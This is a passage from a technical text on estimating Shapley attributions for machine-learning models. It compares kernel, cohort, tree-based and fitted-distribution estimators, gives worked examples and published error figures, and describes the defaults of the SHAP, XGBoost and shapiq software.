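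The best estimator depended on the distribution of the features. When they were normal, assuming a normal distribution and sampling from it was usually best. This method is covered in the section on fitted distributions. Kernel averaging did best when the data had two peaks, especially when these were far apart. Kernel SHAP did worst of these methods in almost every setting with dependent features.

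The kernel worked well for coalitions of up to about three features, but the fitted distributions did better for larger ones. Matches become scarce as more features are known, while a normal distribution needs only means and covariances, which an analyst can estimate from all the data. Aas and colleagues therefore combined the two, using the kernel for coalitions of up to three features and a fitted distribution for the rest. With ten features, the kernel covers only 175 of the 1,022 coalitions that are neither empty nor full.

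The following errors are for ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a tree-based model. Each is the average absolute error of a single attribution.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (independence) | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Kernel, σ = 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Kernel up to three features, then copula | 0.236 |
| Kernel up to three features, then normal distribution | 0.199 |

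Switching to a normal distribution for the larger coalitions cut the kernel's error by about a third, even though the data were far from normal. The errors are averages over test points from the same distribution as the training data, so they mostly reflect ordinary cases and could hide large errors at rare ones.

The correct attributions for real data are unknown, so Aas and colleagues used their mortgage data to check how realistic the hybrid samples were. They generated 1,000 samples for each of four customers and three coalitions, and measured each sample's average distance to its ten nearest real observations. The combined method's samples were closer to real data than Kernel SHAP's when the known and unknown features were strongly correlated, and the two methods did equally well when the features were almost uncorrelated.

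### Cohorts of real cases

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, avoid hybrid samples. For each feature, an analyst decides which values count as similar to the target's. For a yes-or-no feature, this normally means the same value, while for a numeric feature it can mean a value within some distance δ of the target's, within some percentage of it, or in the same bin. The cohort for a coalition *S* contains every observation similar to the target on all features in *S*, and *v(S)* is the model's average prediction over that cohort. This is exact matching when only identical values count as similar.

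Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) give a small example in *Variable importance without impossible data*. It has three binary features, coded 0 and 1, and the model is *f* = *x₁* − 2*x₂*, which does not use *x₃*. The data contain every combination of feature values once, except (1, 1, 0), which is missing. The target is (0, 0, 0).

| Known features | Cases in the cohort | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
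| None | 7 | −0.43 |
| *x₁* | 4 | −1 |
| *x₂* | 4 | 0.5 |
| *x₃* | 3 | −0.33 |
| *x₁*, *x₂* | 2 | 0 |
| *x₁*, *x₃* | 2 | −1 |
| *x₂*, *x₃* | 2 | 0.5 |
| All | 1 | 0 |

The attributions are −0.55 for *x₁*, 0.95 for *x₂* and 0.03 for *x₃*. They would be −0.5, 1 and 0 if the missing combination, (1, 1, 0), were included. The 0.03 is correct if that combination can never occur, but it is an estimation error if the combination is missing only by chance.

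The attributions add up to the average prediction in the fully refined cohort (the cases similar to the target on every feature) minus the overall average. This total can differ from the target's own prediction minus the overall average. In the example of the flats, the target's predicted rent was 1,400 and the overall average was 1,090. If the fully refined cohort contained the target and two other flats with predictions of 1,300 and 1,200, its average would be 1,300. The attributions would then add up to 210, leaving 100 of the target's predicted rent unexplained.

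Cohort Shapley can be computed from a model's predictions without running the model. Mase and colleagues applied it to the scores that COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, gave 5,278 defendants. Outside researchers cannot run COMPAS. Race was not an input to the tool, but the attribution to race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White one. The data suited the method because the features were coarse, with three age groups and five levels of prior arrests.

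### How quickly the neighbours run out

Suppose there are 10,000 observations of independent standard normal features, and two values count as similar if they differ by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The table shows the expected number of observations in the cohort besides the target, for a target at 0 on every known feature and for one at 3 on every known feature.

| Known features | Target at 0 | Target at 3 |
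|---|---|---|
| 1 | 797 | 9 |
| 2 | 63 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 5 | less than 0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.4 | less than 0.00001 |

So even an ordinary target usually has no matches once four features are known, and the target at 3 usually has none once two are known. Gaussian weights with a bandwidth of 0.1 help only a little. With one known feature, the effective sample size is about 1,400 for the target at 0 and 17 for the target at 3. Correlation between features raises the counts for targets that follow the usual pattern and lowers them for those that don't.

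When the target is the only case in a cohort, *v(S)* equals *f(x)*. If this happens for every coalition of one feature or more, the result is the equal split that exact matching produces. If it happens only from two features upwards, as at 3, the attributions are

$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-\text{mean prediction}}{d}+\frac{v(\{i\})-\bar v}{d-1}$$

where *v̄* is the average of *v* over the *d* single-feature coalitions. Each feature gets an equal share plus a small correction.

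For example, suppose there are ten features, the model is *f* = 10*x₁*, and the target has the value 3 on every feature. The prediction is 30 and the mean is 0, so the correct attributions are 30 for *x₁* and 0 for the rest. The cohort for *x₁* alone has an average prediction of about 30. The cohort for any other single feature has about nine cases with an average prediction near 0, plus the target at 30, so its average is about 3. The formula gives *x₁* about 5.7 and each of the nine dummy features about 2.7. Together, the dummy features get more than four-fifths of the credit.

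A narrow bandwidth causes the same collapse in Aas and colleagues' method if the target is in the background data, because the target's own row gets nearly all the weight. Without that row, the nearest observation gets nearly all the weight instead. The estimate then depends on that one observation's values for the unknown features, so it is noisy but does not automatically collapse to *f(x)*.

Resampling can fail to reveal the problem. Mase and colleagues estimate uncertainty by recomputing the attributions 1,000 times, each time with new random weights on the observations. If the target is the only observation in its cohort, the cohort average is *f(x)* whatever the weights, so the coalitions with the least data add nothing to the estimated uncertainty.

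### Widening the window

Wider windows prevent the collapse but introduce bias. In cohort Shapley, if everything counts as similar, every cohort is the whole dataset and all the attributions are zero.

The bias is worst at extreme points because most or all of the neighbours are on one side. Suppose *f* = *x₁* + *x₂*, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the target has *x₁* = 3. The expected value of *x₂* is then 2.4, so the correct *v*({1}) is 5.4. Many more neighbours are below 3 than above it, so with a bandwidth of 0.5 their weighted average of *x₁* is about 2.4 instead of 3. Their average of *x₂* is therefore about 1.92.

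Aas and colleagues' method keeps *x₁* at 3 in the hybrid samples, so it gives 3 + 1.92 = 4.92. Averaging the neighbours' actual predictions with the same weights gives 2.4 + 1.92 = 4.32, which more than doubles the error. Using only real cases is therefore less accurate at extreme points, because the average also uses the wrong value for the known feature, 2.4 instead of 3. At *x₁* = 0 the neighbours on either side balance, and both methods are correct. More data would not reduce these errors unless the analyst also narrowed the bandwidth.

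### Many features

With many known features, distances become too similar to be useful. For normally distributed features and a typical target, the squared distance $D_S^2$ to a random observation averages 2 however many features are known, but its standard deviation is √(6/|*S*|), which shrinks as features are added and is about 0.8 with ten known features.

If the squared distances of two observations differ by that amount, the closer one gets more than 10¹⁶ times the weight of the other at σ = 0.1, so the nearest observation usually determines the whole estimate. At σ = 1, the closer one gets only about 1.5 times the weight, and the result is close to the marginal value. The range of useful σ values between these extremes is narrow.

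Cohorts have a similar problem. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, note that the fully refined cohort is very often just the target. A step in one of their proofs shows that the same is true of most other cohorts. An observation that differs from the target on *m* features can be in a coalition's cohort only if the coalition contains none of those features, which is true of one coalition in 2^*m*. Suppose there are 40 features and 10,000 observations, each of which differs from the target on at least 20 features. Then at most 1% of coalitions have a cohort that includes any observation besides the target.

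Hama and colleagues use this fact to speed up the computation. They approximate cohort Shapley by replacing the sum over coalitions with an integral, and prove that the two are close when there are many features because most cohorts contain little more than the target. This makes the method practical for 1,024 features but doesn't address the lack of similar cases.

### Similarity is a judgement

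Mase and colleagues accept that defining similarity is a burden, but argue that it is better than leaving the definition to another opaque model. If someone claims an algorithm is unfair, people can check the rule to see who was compared with whom. This is an advantage for features such as age groups, where experts can defend a boundary. But the boundary may still be wrong, and small differences in wording can matter a lot.

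In a study of Boston house prices, Mase and colleagues counted values as similar if they differed by less than a tenth of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Hama and colleagues used a tenth of the full range for particle collision data. For 10,000 standard normal observations, the first rule allows a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations, so a target at 0 would match about 26% of the observations on one feature. The second allows about 0.77 standard deviations, and the same target would match about 56%. The full range also depends on the two most extreme observations, so a single outlier can increase the allowed difference for every target.

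Tests do not settle which rule or method is better. Hama and colleagues compared cohort Shapley with a version of Aas and colleagues' kernel that averages observed predictions, using 16 features of the particle collisions. They scored each method by how quickly its highest-ranked features moved the prediction. When they measured this by the change in cohort averages, cohort Shapley scored 10.2 and the kernel 6.6. When they changed the model's inputs instead, the kernel scored 8.8 and cohort Shapley 5.8. Cohort Shapley's advantage in the first test is not surprising, because that test used the same kind of average that defines the method.

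Sundararajan and Najmi repeated their diabetes study for 20 patients, using windows of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations instead of exact matches. The attributions changed with the window, including those of S2, a blood measurement and one of the dummy features. They concluded that smoothing makes the attributions less sensitive to noise, but that it is still unclear how much to smooth.

A rough count suggests why neither window was clearly right. The training set had about 330 patients. If the features were independent and normal, a patient with average values would have about 26 matches on one feature and 2 on two features with the narrower window, and about 52 on one, 8 on two and 1 on three with the wider window. The features are correlated, so the real counts differ, but with ten features most coalitions would have few or no matches under either window.

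## Reading conditional averages from a tree

Kernel and cohort methods leave the analyst to decide which observations count as similar to the target point. When the model is a decision tree, its structure already groups the observations. A decision tree is a series of splits, which are yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres. Each split sends a case down one of two branches, and the last branch ends in a leaf that holds the prediction. The training software stores how many observations went down each branch.

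Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) used these counts to estimate *v(S)* in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Their method, TreeSHAP, requires no bandwidth and no data beyond what the model already stores. A later version, interventional TreeSHAP, computes the marginal value from a separate background dataset. The original is now called path-dependent TreeSHAP.

Most tree models in use combine hundreds of trees. The popular packages XGBoost and LightGBM build each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and add up the trees' outputs. Because Shapley attributions are linear, a feature's attribution for the whole model is the sum of its attributions for the individual trees, so a single tree is enough to show how the method works.

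### Following the splits

To estimate *v(S)* for a target point, path-dependent TreeSHAP works down from the top of the tree:

1. Start at the first split with a weight of 1.
2. If the split uses a feature in *S*, follow the branch that the target takes and keep the weight.
3. If the split uses a feature outside *S*, follow both branches. Multiply the weight on each by the share of the training observations at that split that went that way.
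4. At every leaf reached, multiply the leaf's prediction by the weight. The sum over these leaves is the estimate of *v(S)*.

Repeating this for each of the 2^*d* coalitions would take far too long with many features. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to send all the coalitions down the tree together, recording what proportion of the coalitions of each size reaches each branch. The sizes have to stay separate because the Shapley formula weights coalitions by size. Computing time then grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every added feature. They explained a prediction from an XGBoost model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP is "exact" in the sense that it doesn't sample coalitions and so has no sampling noise, but the values of *v(S)* it uses are still estimates.

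The weak point is step 3. An observation lands in a leaf if it passes every split on the way there. If *A₁*, …, *A_K* are the events of passing those splits, the correct weight for the leaf is

$$P(\text{leaf}\mid x_S)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}P(A_i\mid A_1,\dots,A_{i-1},x_S)$$

For a split on an unknown feature, path-dependent TreeSHAP replaces the factor with *P(Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)*, which does not condition on *x_S*. This assumes that, among the observations that reach a split, the branch they take does not depend on the known features. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the "path dependency issue".

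A known feature affects only the weights below its own splits. At each such split, the walk follows the target's branch, so the counts further down come from observations on the target's side. If the tree splits on all the known features before any unknown one, the estimate therefore resembles the conditional value. If it splits on all the unknown features first, the estimate is the marginal value. Any other arrangement gives a mixture that depends on the order of the splits.

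If all the features are independent, the omission does no harm, and the weights converge to the correct ones.

### Two trees for the same model

Suppose two features each take the value 0 or 1 and are usually equal. (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 0.45, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 0.05. The model predicts 1 at (1, 1) and 0 everywhere else, so the mean prediction is 0.45. The target is (1, 1), so *f(x)* = 1.

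Two trees can represent this model. One splits on *x₁* first, predicts 0 if *x₁* = 0, and otherwise splits on *x₂*. The other swaps the two features. Both make the same prediction for every input.

In the tree that splits on *x₁* first, the walk follows the branch for *x₁* = 1 if only *x₁* is known. Of the observations there, 90% have *x₂* = 1, so the estimate is 0.9. If only *x₂* is known, the walk takes both branches at the first split, each with a weight of 0.5. One branch ends in a prediction of 0, and on the other, the walk follows *x₂* = 1 to a prediction of 1, so the estimate is 0.5.

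| Method | *v* with only *x₁* known | *v* with only *x₂* known | Attribution of *x₁* | Attribution of *x₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Marginal value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Tree splitting on *x₁* first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Tree splitting on *x₂* first | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

The conditional and marginal attributions agree here because the two features play identical roles, so any value function that treats them alike must divide the total of 0.55 equally. Path-dependent TreeSHAP instead uses the conditional value for the feature at the top of the tree and the marginal value for the one below, which gives the top feature more than six times as much credit. Splitting on either feature first is equally good for training, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule may decide which one is at the top.

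All the probabilities in this example are exact, so the error of 0.2 in each attribution is structural bias that more data would not reduce.

The result can fall outside the range between the conditional and marginal answers. In the earlier example of the ten flats, the conditional attributions were 185 for size and 125 for the balcony, and the marginal attributions were 230 and 80. A tree that splits on size first gives 260 and 50, and a tree that splits on the balcony first gives 155 and 155.

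A model with many trees may use both orders, and some of the errors then cancel. Averaging the two trees in the table gives each feature the correct 0.275, but only because the example is symmetric. For the flats, averaging the two trees gives 207.50 for size and 102.50 for the balcony, which matches neither definition.

### Published counterexamples

Lundberg and colleagues presented the procedure as an estimate of the conditional value. Users questioned this in online discussions, and Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that the procedure can give the wrong weights. Their example is a dataset of six rows, in which (0, 0) and (1, 1) appear twice each and (0, 1) and (1, 0) once each. The tree splits on *x₁* and then on *x₂*. Suppose only *x₂* = 0 is known. Two of the three matching rows have *x₁* = 0, so the correct estimate weights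 the prediction at (0, 0) by 2/3 and the prediction at (1, 0) by 1/3. The algorithm weights each by 1/2, because it uses all six rows, half of which have *x₁* = 0.

They also proved that no simple repair exists, because computing Shapley attributions exactly from the conditional averages in a dataset is "#P-hard", even for decision trees. This means that it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The result has limited practical importance, though, because an analyst with ten features can go through all the coalitions, and matching the dataset's conditional averages exactly is a poor goal when data are sparse.

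Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, compared the method with the marginal value instead. This is a fair comparison too, because the walk down the tree is the same algorithm that Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001 for approximating marginal averages. Their example has 2,500 observations and two trees with the same four leaves:

| Leaf | Observations | Prediction |
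|---|---|---|
| *x₁* low, *x₂* low | 500 | 10 |
| *x₁* low, *x₂* high | 250 | −5 |
| *x₁* high, *x₂* low | 250 | −5 |
| *x₁* high, *x₂* high | 1,500 | 10 |

The target is low on both features, so its prediction is 10, and the mean prediction is 7. With the tree that splits on *x₁* first, the estimate is 5 when only *x₁* is known and −0.5 when only *x₂* is known. The attribution of *x₁* is therefore ½(5 − 7) + ½(10 + 0.5) = 4.25. With the other tree, the two estimates are swapped, so the attribution of *x₁* is −1.25. The marginal attribution is 1.5 for both trees.

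So *x₁* appears to have raised the prediction in one tree and lowered it in the other, although the trees make the same predictions. Liu and colleagues then showed that the shares of observations in each leaf converge to fixed probabilities as the data grow, so the attribution from the first tree stays near 4.25. The estimator is therefore inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the correct value.

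The same thing happened with XGBoost models trained on simulated data with two features whose correlation was only 0.3. The experiment was repeated 100 times each with 500 and 5,000 observations, and the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP did not shrink with the larger sample.

They also measured the effect on 96 real datasets. For each one, they split an XGBoost model into main effects and interactions and measured each component's importance by its average absolute size. In 33 datasets, the path-dependent and marginal calculations differed by more than 30% on the importance of at least one leading component. In census data on income, the marginal calculation showed that being of prime working age went with a slightly higher prediction for husbands, beyond the separate effects of age and of being a husband, but not for wives. The path-dependent calculation showed no such effect for either.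 These figures are averages over whole datasets, so they don't directly measure the error in a single attribution.

### What a split leaves out

Even when a known feature comes first in the tree, the walk uses only the side of the split that the target falls on. If the tree splits *x₁* at 10 and the target's value is 8, the walk conditions on "*x₁* is below 10" instead of "*x₁* is 8".

Suppose a branch contains the 100 training observations with *x₁* below 10. Ninety of them have *x₁* below 5, and 9 of these have a high *x₂*. The other ten have *x₁* between 7 and 9, and 8 of these have a high *x₂*. If the model predicts 1 for a high *x₂* and 0 otherwise, the estimate for a target with *x₁* = 8 is 0.17, the share of the whole branch with a high *x₂*. Among the ten observations close to the target, the share is 0.8.

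The training algorithm did not add a split near 7 because it places splits where they improve the prediction of the outcome. Here *x₁* carries information about *x₂* but adds nothing about the outcome once *x₂* is known, so another split on *x₁* would not improve the model's predictions. Data points in the same group of a tree have similar predictions, but their other features can differ.

The problem is worst at the edge of the data, because an outer leaf has no outer boundary. Take two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, and a tree whose highest split on *x₁* is at 1.5. A target at *x₁* = 3 then shares a branch with every observation above 1.5. The average of *x₂* in that branch is about 1.55, while the correct average for a target at 3 is 2.4. A target at 5 gets the same 1.55, although the correct average is 4. (With a bandwidth of 0.5, kernel averaging gave 1.92 for the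 target at 3.)

In return, the estimate is always defined. Every branch contains training observations, so even an unusual target has some to average over, and the attributions do not fall back to the equal split that exact matching produces. For an isolated target, the method replaces a large estimation error with a large approximation error, which is harder to notice because the output looks the same for an ordinary target as for one far outside the data. In Zhao and colleagues' example, half the credit for an outlier at *x₁* = 5 went to a feature that the model ignored. A tree that never splits on *x₁* would correctly give that feature zero.

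However, a feature that appears in no split cannot change the walk, so its attribution is always zero, even if it is strongly correlated with features that the model uses. A correct conditional attribution would usually give such a correlated feature some credit. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a feature outside the formula was correlated with some of the features in it and should have received 5.47% of the total importance, but TreeSHAP assigned it 0.09%.

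In a model with many trees, the condition also changes from tree to tree. A target at 8 might count as "below 10" in one tree, count as "between 7 and 12" in another, and have no condition in a third. The final estimate sums over these conditions and does not correspond to any single group of observations.

### Repairing the weights

Zhou and colleagues put the missing *x_S* back into each factor. At every split, they train a random forest (an average of many trees) on the observations that reached that split, to predict from the known features which branch an observation takes. To limit the number of forests, they keep only the few features that best predict each split. They apply this to a small tree that imitates the original model and has a simple additive model in each leaf. Fitting a new tree to predict the model's output from the known features alone is a different approach, covered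 in "Predicting the conditional average by regression".

They tested the repair on a linear model with 13 features in correlated groups. At a correlation of 0.9, the squared error in the features' shares of importance was 0.0002 for their method and 0.15 for TreeSHAP. The comparison is not quite fair, because the correct shares measured how much of the variance in the predictions each feature accounts for, while TreeSHAP's shares came from the average absolute size of its attributions. Still, TreeSHAP's error was only 0.004 at zero correlation, so most of its error at 0.9 probably came from the dependence between features.

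Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, return to the data to count observations. They start from the fact that the conditional value is a sum over leaves:

$$v(S)=\sum_{\text{leaves}}(\text{prediction of the leaf})\times P(\text{leaf}\mid x_S)$$

Only leaves the target could reach, given its known values, contribute to the sum. The two estimators differ in how they calculate the probability.

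The discrete estimator takes the observations that match the target on every feature in *S* and finds the share of them in each leaf. Weighting the leaf predictions by these shares gives the average prediction over the matching observations, so the estimator is equivalent to exact matching. For continuous features, Amoukou and colleagues first cut each feature into ten bins with equal numbers of observations. The estimator is consistent for features that really are discrete, but, as with exact matching, there are often too few matching observations.

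Each bin enters the model as its own yes-or-no column, and software often stores categories such as occupation in the same way. Analysts often compute an attribution for each column and add them up. Amoukou and colleagues show that the sum generally differs from the attribution of the original feature, because splitting one feature into several changes the set of coalitions. All the columns of a feature should enter and leave a coalition together. In a model of census data with four categorical features, adding up the column attributions instead changed the ranking of the features in 10% of cases.

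The leaf estimator relaxes the matching condition to suit the tree. For each leaf the target could reach, it works as follows:

1. Count the observations in the leaf.
2. Count all the observations in the dataset whose values on *S* lie within the leaf's boundaries, whatever their other features are.
3. Divide the first count by the second.
4. Once every such leaf has a ratio, rescale the ratios so that they add up to 1, and use them as the weights.

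Step 2 removes the dependence on the position of the known features, because it applies their boundaries to the whole dataset rather than to the observations that reached one particular split. The rescaling is necessary because each leaf has its own boundaries, so the ratios are shares of different groups. (The fast algorithm printed in the paper omits the rescaling, which anyone implementing it should check.)

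The leaf estimator only partly solves the two-tree example. Take the tree that splits on *x₁* first, and suppose only *x₂* = 1 is known. The target could reach two leaves. The leaf for *x₁* = 0 has no boundary on *x₂*, so its ratio is 0.5/1 = 0.5. The leaf for (1, 1) has a ratio of 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Rescaling turns these into 0.36 and 0.64, so the estimate is 0.64, which is closer to the correct 0.9 than TreeSHAP's 0.5. The attributions become about 0.40 and 0.15, compared with 0.475 and 0.075 from TreeSHAP and the correct 0.275 each. If the tree also split the *x₁* = 0 branch on *x₂*, the estimate would be exactly 0.9.

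The boundaries also remain as coarse as the tree makes them. Amoukou and colleagues note that the leaf estimator is consistent if the leaves shrink towards single points as the amount of data grows. In a fixed tree, the leaves do not shrink, and the outer ones stay open-ended.

### How much the leaf estimator helps

Amoukou and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data so that they could compute the correct attributions. They generated 10,000 observations of five normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, and an outcome that was a linear function of the features. They trained a tree-based model on these data and explained its predictions for 1,000 new points. For each point, they divided the error in each attribution by the size of the correct attribution and summed the results over the five features.

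The average total error was 3.31 for TreeSHAP and 0.90 for the leaf estimator, or about 66% and 18% per feature. The leaf estimator also correctly identified the features with the highest and lowest attributions 94% of the time, compared with 86% for TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent but fell behind as their correlation increased from 0 to 0.99. When the features were binned, the discrete estimator was also much more accurate than TreeSHAP.

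Relative errors become very large when the correct attribution is close to zero, so a few small attributions may account for much of the 3.31. Amoukou and colleagues describe the model as a random forest in the main text and as a single decision tree in the appendix, which matters because errors from the order of the splits can partly cancel across many trees. The 1,000 points came from the same distribution as the training data, so the totals include few points from low-density regions, where the leaf estimator shares TreeSHAP's weakness.

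*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, tests this more directly by comparing estimates of *v(S)* itself for a coalition of one feature in a tree with three features. TreeSHAP's estimate was far from the exact conditional value over much of the range, while the leaf-based estimate stayed close to it.

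The extra accuracy takes time, because the leaf estimator goes through the data for every leaf. Amoukou and colleagues timed both methods on XGBoost models with default settings:

| Dataset | Features | Predictions explained | Leaf estimator | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 1,000 | 64 s | 3.3 s |
| Boston housing | 13 | 506 | 8.8 s | 0.13 s |
| Simulated | 500 | 1,000 | 65 s | 0.10 s |

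Computing 1,000 explanations takes about a minute, which is fast enough for most purposes. The time depends mainly on the depth of the trees, because only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's weight. Explanations with 500 features therefore took no longer than explanations with 12.

### Marginal values from a tree

Interventional TreeSHAP computes the marginal value from a tree without any assumption about the order of the splits. It compares the target with one background observation at a time. At each split, it follows the branch they share or, if they differ, the target's branch when the split feature is in *S* and the background observation's branch otherwise. A coalition therefore leads to a given leaf only if it includes certain features and excludes certain others. The documentation of shapiq, a Python package for Shapley methods, describes this as dividing the features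 into those fixed by the explained point and those fixed by the reference.

This division makes the Shapley formula easy to evaluate. Suppose a leaf with prediction *c* requires *a* features from the target and *b* from the background observation. Then each of the *a* features gains

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

and each of the *b* features loses

$$c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

Adding these amounts over the leaves and averaging over the background observations gives the marginal attributions.

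In the two-tree example, 45% of the background observations are (1, 1), like the target, and contribute nothing to the attributions. Another 45% are (0, 0). For these, both features must come from the target to reach the leaf that predicts 1, so each gains ½. For the 5% at (0, 1), only *x₁* has to come from the target, and it gains 1. For the 5% at (1, 0), *x₂* gains 1. Each feature's attribution is therefore 0.45 × ½ + 0.05 × 1 = 0.275. Both trees give this answer because it depends only on their predictions.

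The cost is proportional to the number of explained points times the number of background observations. Liu and colleagues developed FastPD to avoid this. ("PD" stands for partial dependence, another name for the marginal average.) It has two stages:

1. For each leaf, and for each subset of the features on the way to it, record which background observations would reach the leaf if the tree ignored its splits on that subset.
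2. For a target point and a coalition *S*, find the leaves whose boundaries contain the target's values on *S*. Multiply each leaf's prediction by the share of all background observations recorded for it when the splits on *S* are ignored, and add up the results.

The shares here come from the whole background dataset, whereas path-dependent TreeSHAP takes them from the observations at one split. If only *x₁* is known in the two-tree example, the share for the leaf at (1, 1) is 50%, because half of all observations have *x₂* = 1. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would use 90%, the share within the branch for *x₁* = 1.

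Because the first stage does not involve the target, FastPD runs it once and reuses the results. For 8,000 explained points and 8,000 background observations, with 20 trees of depth 5, interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds and FastPD took 1.26 seconds. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09 seconds, and running the model on every hybrid sample took almost four hours. An algorithm that Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published in 2023 was as fast as FastPD, but it gives only the attributions, while FastPD also gives *v(S)* for every coalition. FastPD's time and memory grow exponentially with depth, so it suits the shallow trees typical of XGBoost and LightGBM better than deep ones.

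Liu and colleagues proved that FastPD is consistent for the marginal value, and the same is true of interventional TreeSHAP if it uses all the background data. Both were more accurate than path-dependent TreeSHAP at estimating the marginal value even when the features were uncorrelated. Each of their averages uses all the background observations, while the path-dependent shares deep in a tree may depend on only a handful.

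### Software defaults

Both versions are called "TreeSHAP", and which one an analyst gets depends on the software and often on a single argument. According to the SHAP package's current documentation, its tree explainer has used an "auto" setting since version 0.47. This setting runs the interventional version if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Gnasso's statement that recent releases use the marginal value by default is therefore true only when the analyst supplies background data.

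XGBoost and LightGBM have built-in TreeSHAP implementations, which Liu and colleagues identify as path-dependent. The tree explainer in shapiq also uses the path-dependent version by default.

| Software | Default version | Data for the averages |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, without background data | Path-dependent | Training counts stored in the model |
| SHAP, with background data | Interventional | A sample of the background data |
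| XGBoost and LightGBM, built in | Path-dependent | Training counts stored in the model |
| shapiq | Path-dependent | Training counts stored in the model |

None of these defaults estimates the conditional value correctly when features are dependent. Two analysts can also get different attributions from the same XGBoost model if only one of them passes a dataset to the explainer. For a two-class XGBoost model, SHAP explains the log odds by default and can explain probabilities only with the interventional version.

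The tree explainer's documentation recommends a background sample of 100 to 1,000 observations, but SHAP's standard tool for handling background data keeps at most 100 by default and draws a random subsample from anything larger. An analyst who supplies 10,000 rows may therefore get averages over 100 without noticing. In 2024 CloseChoice, a contributor to the package, proposed a warning for this case in *improve transparency concerning background samples*. The warning would tell users to raise the limit by wrapping the data in a "masker" object with a larger `max_samples`.

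Whether 100 background observations are enough depends on how much the attributions vary from one observation to the next. In the two-tree example, the standard error of each attribution is about 0.03 with 100 observations, roughly a tenth of the attribution, and about 0.01 with 1,000. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on 96 datasets, using 100 background observations instead of all of them changed the importance of a leading component by more than 30% in 9 datasets, and using 50 did so in 18. They suggest computing the results with 100 observations and again with 200, and using a larger sample if the two disagree.

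## Sampling the missing features from a fitted distribution

The splits of a tree model describe how the features predict the outcome, not how they depend on each other. To model that dependence directly, an analyst can fit a distribution to the features and sample the unknown ones from it. Because the fitted distribution also covers the gaps between observations, it gives an answer at every target point, even where the data don't support one.

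The methods in this section share one procedure for estimating *v(S)*:

1. Fit a joint distribution to the features in the background data.
2. Draw values for the unknown features from this distribution, given the target's values on *S*. Repeat this *K* times.
3. Join each draw to the target's values on *S* and run the model on the completed input.
4. Average the *K* predictions.

The first step does not involve the model, so one fit can serve every model that uses the same features.

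### More draws or a better fit

More draws reduce the sampling error. If the predictions on the completed inputs have a standard deviation of *s*, the average over *K* draws has a standard error of *s*/√*K*, so a hundred times as many draws make it ten times smaller. Extra draws do not correct errors in the fitted distribution, so the average can still converge to the wrong value.

In *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020) compared 100 and 1,000 draws from a normal distribution fitted to categorical data. Using 1,000 draws roughly tripled the computing time but changed the average error of the attributions by less than 2%, sometimes increasing it, so nearly all of the error came from the fit.

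Error in the fit can be estimation error or approximation error. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2021) show both in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*. They simulated ten skewed, strictly positive features, trained a random forest and explained 100 new predictions, repeating this 20 times for each training set size. The table gives the average absolute error of a single attribution.

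| Fitted distribution | 100 observations | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate normal | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Conditional inference trees | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Autoencoder | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.022 |

The normal distribution and the Gaussian copula stop improving at 1,000 observations. By then their parameters are accurate, and the remaining error arises because neither has the right shape for these data. The trees and the autoencoder are more flexible and keep improving. (Each training set also produced its own random forest, so the columns do not describe exactly the same model.)

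### The multivariate normal distribution

A multivariate normal distribution has only the features' means *μ* and covariances Σ as parameters. Write *S̄* for the unknown features. Aas and colleagues use the standard result that the unknown features, given the known ones, are again normally distributed, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)$$

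$$\Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

The first formula shifts the overall means of the unknown features in proportion to how far the target's known values are from their own means. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, the mean of *x₂* given *x₁* is ρ*x₁* and its variance is 1 − ρ².

With a correlation of 0.8 and a target at *x₁* = 3, the draws of *x₂* therefore have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Both values are exact for normal data. In the same example, kernel averaging gave a mean of 1.92 and the tree gave 1.55. The fitted normal distribution is more accurate because it doesn't require observations near 3.

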